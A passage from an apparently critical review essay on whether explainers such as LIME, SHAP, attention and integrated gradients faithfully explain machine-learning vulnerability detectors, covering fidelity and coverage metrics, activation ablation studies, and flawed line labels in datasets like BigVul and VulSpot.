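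A harder test is to rewrite the code without changing what it does. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) implements 11 such edits, including renaming identifiers and reordering unrelated statements. The paper also reports that the edited code was no less natural, as measured by a language model, so the objection about unfamiliar input is weaker here than for deletion.

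But harmless edits often change the prediction itself. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) tested edits such as removing comments, inserting an empty `if(0) {}` and renaming variables to `VAR0`, `VAR1` and so on. Renaming affected the predictions most. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), edits to loops and conditions lowered most models' performance to some degree, though UniXcoder's fell by only 0.1% on average.

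Cao and colleagues point out that small changes to the input easily alter the explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP. Some of that instability may come from the detector, because if renaming `buf` changes what the detector relies on, a faithful explanation has to change too. A fairer test would keep only the edits that leave the detector's predicted probability nearly unchanged. Even then, an OR detector, which responds to either of two cues, could switch from one cue to the other without changing its output.

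Comparing explainers has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues give examples of two functions that the graph detector ReVeal correctly flagged, one in the network tool tcpdump and one in the download tool curl. Five explainers produced varied highlights, and none marked the line that the fix had changed. If all five are meant to measure the same thing, at least some must be misleading, but they may be measuring different things, as single deletion and Shapley values do for the OR detector.

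Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence that the highlighted lines are the ones the model relied on, because explainers can be wrong in the same way. LIME and SHAP both run the detector on code with parts missing, so if the detector behaves oddly on such code, both explanations will be affected.

Two explanations can also disagree because they explain different models. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) used LIME to explain two models that both predicted that a file in the ActiveMQ project was buggy. Only two of the ten features that LIME selected for one model also appeared in its explanation of the other. The paper concludes that such explanations are hard to trust, but each model may really have used different features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so contradictory explanations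 can both be faithful. Developers still have reason for concern, because an update to the detector could change the reasons for an alert without changing the alert.

### Ten explainers on seven detectors

Cheng and colleagues compared fidelity with the explainers' success at finding the vulnerability. They explained four graph detectors (Devign, ReVeal, IVDetect and DeepWuKong) with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, GradCAM and DeepLift. GradCAM combines a network's final node vectors with their gradients. DeepLift passes scores backward through the network, as LRP does, but compares the input with a reference input. The other three detectors, TokenLSTM, VulDeePecker and SySeVR, read code as a sequence of tokens. The researchers explained these with LIME, SHAP, LRP, gradient times input and another version of DeepLift.

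All seven detectors use older designs than those based on CodeBERT, and the study didn't test large language models. It examined explanations only for vulnerable code that the detectors had correctly flagged.

The test code came from BigVul and from SARD, a collection of test programs for security tools. For SARD, the researchers distinguished triggering lines, where the fault takes effect, from fixing lines, which the repair changes. This shortened example shows the difference:

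```c
char *data = new char[50];
char dest[100];               /* then filled with 99 characters */
memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest));
```

The `memmove` tries to copy 99 bytes out of a 50-byte array. It is the triggering line, but the repair enlarges `data` to 100 bytes, so the declaration of `data` is a fixing line. Coverage is the share of the labelled statements or tokens that the explainer highlights:

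coverage = |highlighted ∩ labelled| / |labelled|

The researchers highlighted the top one, three, five or seven items and compared the results with those from random highlights. They also worked out the highest coverage possible with each number of items.

On SARD, GNNExplainer's fidelity for IVDetect was between 74% and 92%. Its coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for fixing lines. Much of the variation in coverage probably reflects the number of statements highlighted, since a single statement can't cover several labelled ones. In a later experiment on part of SARD, coverage of triggering lines rose from 3% with one highlighted statement to 68% with seven.

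In the same experiment, fidelity fell as more statements were highlighted. Removing GNNExplainer's top statement lowered IVDetect's probability by 0.90 on average, but removing the top seven lowered it by only 0.57. If all seven were evidence for the alert, removing them together should have lowered the probability at least as much as removing the top one. Either some of them were evidence against the alert, or the detector made erratic predictions on graphs missing so many statements.

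Across the study, high fidelity didn't reliably go with high coverage. The table gives the results for SySeVR on SARD, with seven highlighted tokens:

| Explainer | Fidelity | Coverage of fixing lines |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% |
| LRP | 0.69 | 18% |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 19% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 24% |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 25% |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 15% |
| Highest possible | – | 86% |

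DeepLift had the lowest fidelity of the five explainers and the highest coverage. All five beat random tokens by a wide margin on fidelity, but by only 3 to 10 percentage points on coverage.

Results also varied between datasets. LIME's fidelity for SySeVR was 0.86 on SARD but 0.22 on BigVul. On the graph detectors, GradCAM at best covered about 80% of the triggering lines for DeepWuKong, while the other four explainers mostly did worse than random highlights.

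Cheng and colleagues concluded that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, partly because irrelevant edits often flip the prediction. They made 100 random removals of one to three statements or tokens in each function and examined the removals that cleared the alert. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of these touched no triggering or fixing line.

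The figure is less damning than it sounds because most lines in a function have no label, so most random removals would miss the labelled lines anyway. It should be compared with the share of all removals that missed them. Even if the detectors do react to irrelevant code, that is no reason to reject fidelity as a measure of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should reveal such reactions.

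### Low coverage with a faithful explainer

An explainer with low coverage may still be faithful, because the detector may not have used the labelled lines. The same is true of an explainer with a low Detection Alignment score, which Pintore and colleagues use to compare highlights with labelled lines.

In SARD, the triggering lines appear in both the vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, so they do little to help a detector tell the two apart. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiment on part of SARD, removing the triggering lines lowered IVDetect's probability by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.21 for the fixing lines. If those figures are right, a faithful explainer of IVDetect should often leave the triggering lines unmarked.

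A test on repaired code suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise the usual repairs in SARD rather than what causes the faults. The researchers took 100 correctly flagged functions from each of the six SARD subsets and repaired them by hand in new ways. In the example above, they shortened `dest` to 50 bytes or copied only 50 bytes, instead of enlarging `data`. The detectors correctly cleared 10% to 32% of the functions with new repairs, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the original repairs.

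This result is less certain because, in the paper's printed example, a later line still writes to element 99 of `dest` after the repair has shortened the array to 50 bytes. A detector would be right to flag this new overflow. If the tested code had the same mistake, and other hand repairs had similar ones, the detectors' true accuracy was higher than measured. Such mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference, since copying only 50 bytes is a sound repair.

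The evidence that DeepWuKong relied on an irrelevant cue was more direct. Its preprocessing replaces variable names with numbered symbols, and the numbering sometimes differed between a vulnerable function and its repaired version. DeepWuKong classified one such pair of functions correctly, but misclassified both when the researchers changed the order of the numbers.

Pintore and colleagues describe earlier studies that used explainers to show that detectors rely on irrelevant code. This conclusion holds only if the explainers are faithful, and researchers make the same assumption when they blame misplaced highlights on flaws in the detector. Renumbering the variables doesn't involve an explainer, so it can settle whether a detector relies on irrelevant code when highlights alone can't.

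Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by changing what the detectors learned. They retrained four detectors on pairs of functions that differed mainly in their fixing lines, and compared explanations before and after for three of them. For ReVeal, the highlights moved toward the fixing lines, as expected. With seven statements highlighted, GradCAM's coverage of those lines rose from 40% to 68%. But GradCAM's fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.21, and removing the fixing lines lowered ReVeal's predicted probability by 0.15 after retraining, compared with 0.18 before.

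The highlights suggest that ReVeal came to rely more on the fixing lines, but the removal test suggests that it came to rely on them slightly less. The researchers trust the highlights, so their main evidence that ReVeal changed as intended comes from the explainers they were testing. They acknowledge that the study doesn't rigorously test whether explanations describe the model accurately.

Planting a cue would be a cleaner test. A researcher could add a meaningless variable name to every vulnerable function in the training data, train the detector, and confirm that adding or removing the name changes its prediction. The researcher would then know the correct explanation, so an explainer that missed the name would clearly have failed. Finding the name would be weaker evidence that the explainer works on real functions, where the cues are usually more complex.

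### Asking people to rate faithfulness

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, asked people to judge faithfulness. Their explainer, FeatureSHAP, works on models that generate code from a description or summarize code. It divides the input into meaningful parts, such as sentences or top-level statements, and removes different combinations of them. It then estimates each part's Shapley value from how similar the new outputs are to the original. FeatureSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with closed models. Removing one sentence from a prompt also leaves a fairly ordinary prompt.

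Before the survey, the researchers ran an automatic test. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, or an irrelevant statement into code, and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP should give such additions scores near 0. It gave the inserted sentences average scores of 0.010 to 0.049, while random scoring averaged 0.161 to 0.194.

The test is easier than it looks because part of the score is guaranteed to be 0. Removing only the added sentence restores the original prompt, which gives the same output by design.

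An explainer can also do well on this test without examining the model. In a second version, the irrelevant addition came from another task in the same benchmark. The researchers showed GPT-5-mini only the input and the output and asked it to guess which parts of the input mattered. Its average scores for the additions were between 0.014 and 0.031, compared with 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP. FeatureSHAP had better scores in most comparisons, but the margins were small. Vitale and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini could spot the addition because the added text didn't fit the rest.

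For the survey, 37 people each judged six explanations. Nearly half were doctoral students, about a fifth were master's students, and about a fifth worked in industry. For each one, they saw an input, the model's output and FeatureSHAP's highlights. To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked how strongly they agreed that the brightest parts were the most important to the output. The median answer was 4 out of 5 for five of the explanations and 3 for the other.

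The participants couldn't know which parts of the code were important to the model. One example was a Python function, `create_instance`, that sends a request and waits for the operation to finish. The model summarized it as creating a compute instance and waiting for completion. Suppose one model got the first half of that summary from the function's name, and another got it from the code that sends the request. A participant who saw the same summary and highlight for both would have no reason to rate the highlight differently, although it could be faithful to only one of the models.

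The ratings therefore measure plausibility. Participants could judge whether the highlighted parts would have been important to them or were related to the output. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on perception and don't claim the explanations match the model's internal decisions. The survey also included no deliberately wrong highlights for comparison, so we can't tell how readily participants would have rejected a bad explanation.

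Access to the model would help with this problem, though programming experience wouldn't solve it. Participants who could delete the function's name and request a new summary would have some evidence about faithfulness. This is a removal test, so it has the limitations described above.

### Changing the model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can alter its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without changing the input code. Ablation disables a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) describes patching activations between runs on an original prompt and an altered one to find which components change the generated code.

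Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, used ablation to study vulnerability detection in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters. They gave it 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul, without any fine-tuning. For the ablations, they used only functions that the model had classified correctly:

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
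|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The 20 neurons were those whose activity rose most on vulnerable code, and they make up less than 0.2% of the layer. Disabling them halved the number of vulnerable functions the model flagged. This is evidence that the neurons affect the model's predictions, but the results include no comparison with 20 random neurons or a random head, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to vulnerabilities.

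The model also seems to have favoured the answer "safe" from the start. The accuracy figures imply that only about 27% of the correctly classified functions in this test were vulnerable, although the original sample was evenly split. A damaged model that defaulted to "safe" would produce results much like most of those in the table.

Al Atiiq and colleagues propose that the model works mainly by recognising safe code. The attention heads that differed most between safe and vulnerable functions focused more sharply on the safe ones, so they call these heads safety detectors and suggest that the model raises an alert when the heads find nothing. If so, disabling a safety detector should make safe code look vulnerable. Disabling head 2 in layer 0, one of their five leading safety detectors, had nearly the opposite effect: the model still cleared 95.1% of the safe functions but missed 38.5% of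 the vulnerable ones. The heads do behave differently on safe code, but this result counts against the proposed explanation.

In another experiment, the researchers added the average activation from safe functions to the model's activations on vulnerable ones. This changed the verdict most often at layer 14, in over 45% of cases. The objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too, because an average of many functions may not resemble the activations for any real function. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the validity condition to internal changes by allowing only values that the model produces in normal use.

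These experiments identify layers, neurons and heads but not lines of code. One diagram, for a single buffer overflow, comes closest to a line-level account by tracing connections from input tokens, including those of an infinite loop, to the verdict. Those tokens could be highlighted, but the researchers didn't test whether changing them would change the verdict, so the highlight would need the same checks as any other attribution.

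Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same model as it wrote solutions to short Python problems. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Tahimic and Cheng looked for directions that were active mainly before correct solutions or mainly before incorrect ones.

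Adding a direction associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Since the model originally solved 29.9% of the problems, the change would lower its success rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

The researchers then changed the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this direction. That broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. After the change, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be necessary for writing code in general rather than for correctness in particular.

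Another direction predicted errors with an F-measure of 0.821, but predicting an error every time would have scored about 0.82, because about 70% of the solutions were wrong. A more general reason for caution is that, in 2026 research cited by *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests, including tests that alter the model's behaviour.

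This study uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it doesn't provide a line-level account either. Tahimic and Cheng did find that adding the "correct" direction shifted attention toward the prompt's test cases by 14.6 percentage points. They infer that success depends more on the test cases than on the problem description. Removing the test cases and the description in turn would have tested this more directly than measuring attention did.

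*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) also focuses on model components. It disables individual attention heads to find those that affect the safety and correctness of generated code, then uses the results to steer the model.

Researchers could adapt activation patching to test individual lines. For `save_name`, they could run a detector on the original function and on a repaired version with the same number of tokens, then copy only the activations for line 3 from the repaired run into the original one. If the alert disappeared, and patching the other lines had no effect, that would be good evidence that the detector relied on line 3. They would have to patch an early layer, because later layers mix information from line 3 into the vectors for other lines.

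## Do the highlighted lines contain the fault?

The highlighted lines often don't contain the fault, at least according to the labels in the standard datasets. In several studies, they match the labelled lines little better than highlighting the whole function would. Localization accuracy is simpler to test than faithfulness because a researcher only has to compare the highlighted lines with the labelled ones. But the result depends on the labels, and most of the labels in BigVul, the dataset behind much of this evidence, may be wrong.

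### Scoring the overlap

Pintore and colleagues measure the match with a score called Detection Alignment, or DA. An explainer gives each line l a score rₗ between 0 and 1. The label gₗ is 1 if the line is labelled as faulty and 0 if it isn't. Then

DA = Σₗ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σₗ max(rₗ, gₗ)

This is a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. Since every label is 0 or 1, the numerator is the total score of the labelled lines. The denominator is the number of labelled lines plus the total score of the other lines. A perfect highlight has a DA of 1.

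Take the BigVul function in which a detector's attention went to a `memcpy` instead of the labelled `strcpy`. The labelled line scored 0.3538, and the scores of the other lines add up to 7.3921, so

DA = 0.3538 / (1 + 7.3921) = 0.3538 / 8.3921 = 0.042

If the `strcpy` had tied for the highest score, 1, while the other lines kept theirs, DA would still be only 1 / 8.3921 = 0.12. Yet a developer reading down the ranking would find the fault almost immediately. An explainer that spreads its scores over many lines gets a low DA even if it ranks the lines well.

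An explainer that gives every line a score of 1 is a useful baseline because it doesn't distinguish between lines. Its DA is the number of labelled lines divided by the number of lines in the function, which is about 0.07 for the median vulnerable BigVul function. Its average DA over all functions is probably somewhat higher, because a few short functions have a large share of labelled lines.

Pintore and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. They computed DA with attention from the first and last layers, AttnLRP and integrated gradients:

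| Training data | Model | F-measure | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
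| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The ninth model, LineVul trained on PrimeVul, detected almost nothing.

LineVul trained on BigVul has an F-measure of 0.91 but a DA of only 0.09 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of its correct alerts. That may be true, but the DA scores are weak evidence for it. They are only slightly above 0.07, and the study includes no uniform or random highlights for comparison. LineVul's original test also ranked lines by attention, and its top-10 accuracy was 65%. Much of the difference between 65% and 0.12 comes from the two measures scoring different things.

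The Devign rows are another reason for doubt, because DA here has little to do with how well the model detects vulnerabilities. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F-measure of 0.11. The models trained on Devign do about as well, yet their DA is as high as the best detectors'. The model with the lowest F-measure in the table has the highest DA under three of the four attributions.

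Part of the reason is that a vulnerable function counts as 0 if the detector misses it. A detector that flags nearly everything almost never gets this penalty. If Pintore and colleagues' copy of LineVul missed 14% of vulnerable functions, as the original did, its average DA for the functions it flagged would be 0.10 to 0.14. In one of their examples, the detector missed a vulnerable function that maps memory as executable on line 4. Line 8 got the highest score, but even a faithful explanation of a "benign" verdict might well leave the vulnerable line unmarked. Scoring such functions as 0 makes sense when rating a tool overall, but it mixes detection with localization.

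But missed functions can't explain the PrimeVul rows. An F-measure of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9%, or nearly 100 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions. CodeBERT's average DA with first-layer attention is 0.00004, which adds up to about 0.05 over the whole test set, and a single flagged function could contribute that much. Either the highlights on those functions were far worse than uniform ones, or the two columns don't describe the same predictions.

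Truncation, which affected about 40% of the vulnerable functions, lowers DA further. Suppose a function has four labelled lines and three are past the input limit. If those three still count in the denominator, as the formula implies, even a perfect highlight scores only 0.25.

### How many labelled lines get any credit?

Al Debeyan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the 937 vulnerable functions in the BigVul test set that LineVul had correctly flagged. They counted a line as contributing to the alert if its total attribution was positive, and 62% of the labelled lines met that criterion.

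The paper infers that in 38% of cases, LineVul's predictions weren't based on the vulnerable lines. The abstract gives 43%, which matches the conclusion's figure of 57% for the lines that did contribute. The paper doesn't explain the difference between 38% and 43%. The inference also treats a percentage of lines as a percentage of predictions. If three of a function's five labelled lines have positive scores, 40% of the labelled lines are missing from the explanation, but the alert may still be based on the fault.

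The larger problem is that the 62% figure measures recall but not precision. An explainer that gave every line a small positive score would reach 100%. The paper doesn't report what share of all lines had positive scores. If that share was also about 62%, the result is no better than chance.

Marchetto (2024), in *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?*, used SHAP to explain two detectors on Java code and selected the statements with relatively high scores. For JavaBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, the explainer selected 58% of the labelled statements, close to Al Debeyan and colleagues' figure. But it also selected many harmless ones, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.56. Balanced accuracy averages the share of labelled statements selected and the share of unlabelled ones left out, so guessing scores 0.5. For the other detector, VulDeePecker,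 the explainer selected 66% of the labelled statements, and its balanced accuracy was 0.51. JavaBERT's F-measure was 0.88 for whole functions and 0.41 for statements.

Marchetto also found that the tokens most often marked important for JavaBERT were opening brackets, semicolons and the keyword `public`, and took this as a sign of spurious correlations. But these tokens occur in nearly every Java function, so they have far more chances to be marked important than a rare function name does.

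Al Debeyan and colleagues' second finding has a similar weakness. In 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one comment line had a positive score. A comment can't cause an overflow, so if LineVul relied on comments, it relied on a spurious cue. However, any positive score counts, and a function with several comments has several chances to be included in the 39%.

Fortunately, the researchers didn't stop at the highlights. They changed the dataset and retrained the model:

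1. They added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions to the benign examples.
2. They deleted all comments.
3. They removed the functions whose vulnerable and repaired versions were now identical, which reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716.

LineVul's F-measure rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of labelled lines with positive scores rose from 62% to 68%. LineVul therefore doesn't need comments to do well on BigVul. Whether the new model relies more on the faults is still unclear, because the three changes were made together. The third removed thousands of doubtful examples, which may have made the task easier. Deleting comments also shortens functions, so more labelled lines fit within the input limit and can get a score.

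The input limit also makes the 62% hard to interpret. Since 69% of BigVul's labelled lines lie past the limit, no more than about 31% could have had positive scores if those lines counted. The two figures are compatible only if the 62% is an average over functions, leaves out the lines past the limit, or comes from functions much shorter than usual.

The explanations did lead to one clear improvement. When the researchers examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul had missed, they traced most of the errors to truncation. They replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, which accepts longer inputs, and raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. Recall on the original data rose from 88% to 93%. An engineer maintaining a detector can use even unreliable highlights this way, because retraining tests the idea drawn from them.

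### A language model with worked examples

The studies so far explain small models fine-tuned as detectors. *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, 2026) examines Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general code model from 2024 with seven billion parameters. The prompt contained the function to check and several similar functions with their correct answers. Hannan used integrated gradients to score every token in the prompt and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

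On average, fewer than 2% of these tokens were labelled ones, even when the model was right. This sounds damning, but the labelled tokens were only 1.0% to 2.3% of the prompt to begin with. The table compares the average prompt for a vulnerable function with the top 50 tokens for those that the model correctly flagged:

| Dataset | Labelled tokens in prompt | Labelled tokens in top 50 | Example tokens in prompt | Example tokens in top 50 |
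|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul, Python | 1.0% | 0.9% | 77% | 48% |
| SVEN, Python | 1.0% | 0.5% | 75% | 48% |
| PyVul, JavaScript and TypeScript | 1.4% | 0.6% | 82% | 53% |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 2.3% | 1.2% | 71% | 44% |

So the labelled tokens did slightly worse than chance. The worked examples made up 71% to 82% of the prompt but only 40% to 52% of the top 50 tokens, which is less than their proportional share. Hannan concludes from the second figure that the examples absorb most of the attribution. The rest of the top 50 came from the target function and about 122 tokens of instructions, but Hannan doesn't report how many came from each.

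When Hannan ranked only the tokens of the target function, 8% to 16% of the top 50 were labelled. From the average lengths, I'd expect—

very roughly—6% to 11% by chance, and the explainer beat chance on three of the four datasets. This is a weak sign that the highlights point toward the fault within the code itself.

The model's accuracy limits how well any explainer could have located the faults. On the Python functions from PyVul, the model flagged 148 of the 295 vulnerable versions and 80 of the 295 repaired ones. Up to 80 of the correct alerts may therefore be on functions that the model flags with or without the fault. For those functions, a faithful explanation need not favour the labelled tokens.

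Hannan suggests three other explanations. The predictions may really depend largely on the examples, integrated gradients may work poorly on long prompts, or the fault may be a missing check, leaving no token to highlight. NodeMedic gives some evidence on the last of these. Its labels mark where untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, rather than coming from fixes, so there is always a token to highlight. The labelled tokens were still under-represented in the top 50, so missing checks can't be the whole explanation.

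### Training a model to output the lines

An explainer may be unnecessary if the aim is to find the fault. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to flag vulnerable functions and a second, based on CodeT5, to read a vulnerable function and write out the lines it predicts are faulty, much as a summarizer picks sentences from an article.

Sometimes it writes a line that isn't in the function, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` where the code has `strcpy(buffer, input);`. LocVul replaces each invented line with the most similar real one. The results below are averages over ten runs on BigVul, except for the last row, which gives medians:

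| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a labelled line in the top ten | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Share of labelled lines in the top ten | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Harmless lines read before the first labelled one | 0 | 2 |

LocVul's output matched the labelled lines exactly for about 60% of vulnerable functions. It also shows developers where to stop reading, whereas an attribution ranks every line. Replacing the lines that LocVul invented helped only a little, since the top-ten figure was 80.6% without this step.

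LocVul's advantage over attention is much smaller when the developer can read only a fixed share of the lines in a whole codebase. A developer who reads the top-ranked 1% of all lines finds 29.8% of the labelled lines with LocVul and 28.6% with attention.

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues argue that LocVul avoids the misleading patterns that a function-level detector learns. Its second model doesn't inherit those patterns, but it can learn misleading patterns of its own. It was trained only on vulnerable functions, so if the first model flags a harmless function by mistake, the second will presumably highlight lines in it too. And because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses, it may have learned which lines programmers tend to change in a fix, and those lines don't always contain the fault.

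The researchers also removed functions with incomplete line labels from the training and test data. They think this is mainly why attention did 6.4 percentage points better in their test than in LineVul's original one. Removing these functions made the test cleaner, but it probably also removed many vulnerabilities that consist of a missing check.

### When the labelled lines aren't the fault

Al Debeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the lines a fix changes may not be the root cause, and say they know of no dataset that labels root causes. The `save_name` function shows how much depends on the programmer's choice of repair. Here are four ways to fix the same overflow, with the DA of two highlights, one that marks only the `strcpy` on line 3 and one that marks only the harmless `memcpy` on line 4:

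| Repair | Labelled lines | DA, line 3 marked | DA, line 4 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `strcpy` with a bounded copy | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Insert a length check before line 3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Move lines 3 and 4 inside an `if` that checks the length | 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove `buf` and copy at most 15 characters directly into the record | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the third repair, a simple comparison of the two versions marks both lines because their indentation changed. The vulnerable code is identical in all four cases, but only the first repair lets DA distinguish the right highlight from the wrong one.

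*Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) presents VulSpot, a dataset in which 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions were fixed by adding code without deleting or changing any statement. In 4,248 of these functions, comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions line by line marks nothing in the vulnerable version. In another 946, it marks the wrong lines, for example because of new indentation or an added brace. Such fixes are most common for memory leaks (42%) and null-pointer errors (40%).

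VulSpot labels an existing statement instead, usually one that shares a variable with the new code. If the fix inserts a check on a pointer, VulSpot labels the statement that uses the pointer unchecked. For the length check in `save_name`, it would label the `strcpy` on line 3. *TraceVIC* (2026), which searches a project's history for the commit that introduced a vulnerability, takes the nearest meaningful lines above and below the insertion, along with the function's signature. In `save_name`, these would be lines 1, 2 and 3.

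Ouchebara and Dupont's method finds a location for 99.3% of the functions that had none, but the location may be wrong. For 54.5% of these functions, the link follows a specific pattern, such as a check and the use it protects. For 27.7%, the link is only a shared name. The researchers plan to check the rules by hand but have not yet done so.

Fixes also contain unrelated changes. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) reports them in 19% of the patches inspected. *ActiveClean* (2023) describes a commit that changes 12 lines, of which only line 18 fixes the fault, a division by zero on line 19, while the others reorganize the code. Labelling every changed line would produce 11 irrelevant labels and leave the division itself unlabelled. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) lists both irrelevant changes and wrongly identified fixes as kinds of labelling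 error.

Ouchebara and Dupont cite manual audits that found only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with 86% to 92% in PrimeVul. If the 25% holds for the test set, a detector that flagged only the truly vulnerable functions would have a recall of 25%, and its DA could not exceed 0.25 even with perfect highlights.

The same figure casts doubt on the detectors. LineVul flags 86 of every 100 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable. If only 25 of those 100 are vulnerable, at least 61 of the 86 "correct" alerts are on functions without the fault. The lines highlighted in those functions could not contain it, and the high F-measure would mostly show that LineVul can predict BigVul's labels.

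### Three readings of a mismatch

When the highlight doesn't match the label, the label may be wrong, the explainer may be unfaithful, or the detector may rely on a spurious correlation. More than one of these can be true. Pintore and colleagues mostly blame the detector, though they note that testing the explainers could help rule out unfaithfulness.

The label is the easiest to check. An experienced programmer can read the code, preferably without seeing the highlight. For a memory error like the one in `save_name`, a tester can also run the function with a 30-character name under a tool that reports invalid writes. If the label marks the correct location of the fault, the remaining question is whether the explainer or the detector is wrong.

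Two edits can help answer this question. Suppose the label is on line 3 and the highlight is on line 4. The tester first repairs line 3 and leaves line 4 unchanged. The tester then goes back to the original code and replaces `memcpy` with a loop that copies the same 16 bytes, which leaves the overflow in place.

| After repairing line 3 | After replacing `memcpy` | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alert remains | Alert clears | The detector relied on `memcpy`, and the highlight is faithful |
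| Alert clears | Alert remains | The detector relied on line 3, and the highlight is misleading |
| Alert clears | Alert clears | The detector needed both lines, and the highlight shows only one |
| Alert remains | Alert remains | Either line is enough, or the detector relied on something else |

The tester should try several versions of each edit, because a detector may also react to the new loop or the name of the bounded copy. In the last case, making both edits together would distinguish between the two possibilities.

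Some mismatches don't fit neatly into the table. A detector may flag a function because it resembles one from the training data, and then no single line is the reason. Ouchebara and Dupont found that when they split VulSpot at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near copy in the training data, usually their own repaired version. Keeping all the functions from a commit on the same side of the split reduced this to 16%.

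A mismatch can also be harmless. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of models that look for vulnerabilities in code changes, describes an OpenSSL commit that deletes a condition and adds an almost identical one with a renamed buffer type. The added condition is vulnerable, but a model trained on one version of the data often ranked the deleted condition higher. A strict comparison counts this as an error, although a developer looking at the deleted line would probably notice its replacement.

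Blaming the wrong component could lead to a bad remedy. Pintore and colleagues propose using DA during training to reward a detector when its highlights match the labels. If the explainer is faithful and the labels are right, this could teach the detector to rely on the fault. If the explainer isn't faithful, the detector could learn to produce highlights that match the labels while still relying on `memcpy`, which would make its explanations more convincing but no more accurate.

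A larger test could use datasets that pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version, such as VulSpot, which has 14,891 pairs in C and C++. A researcher could compute DA separately for the functions where the repair clears the alert and for those where it doesn't, two groups that Pintore and colleagues' averages combine. When the alert remains after a sound repair, the detector is wrong about the repaired code, whatever the explainer highlights. When the repair clears the alert, the detector responded to the changed code, so a low DA would suggest a problem with the explainer or the labels.

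## Can a language model's written explanation be relied on instead?

A developer can ask a language model why it flagged a function. Unlike highlighting, the written answer can describe a missing check or suggest a repair. It is useful as a claim about the code, which the developer still has to verify. There is much less evidence that the answer describes why the model raised the alert.

An explainer scores the input by examining the model or running it on altered code. A written explanation is more output from the model, not a measurement of it. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the text so far, and nothing in that process ensures that the text describes how the model reached its verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. If the explanation comes first, the verdict may depend on it or on the code alone.

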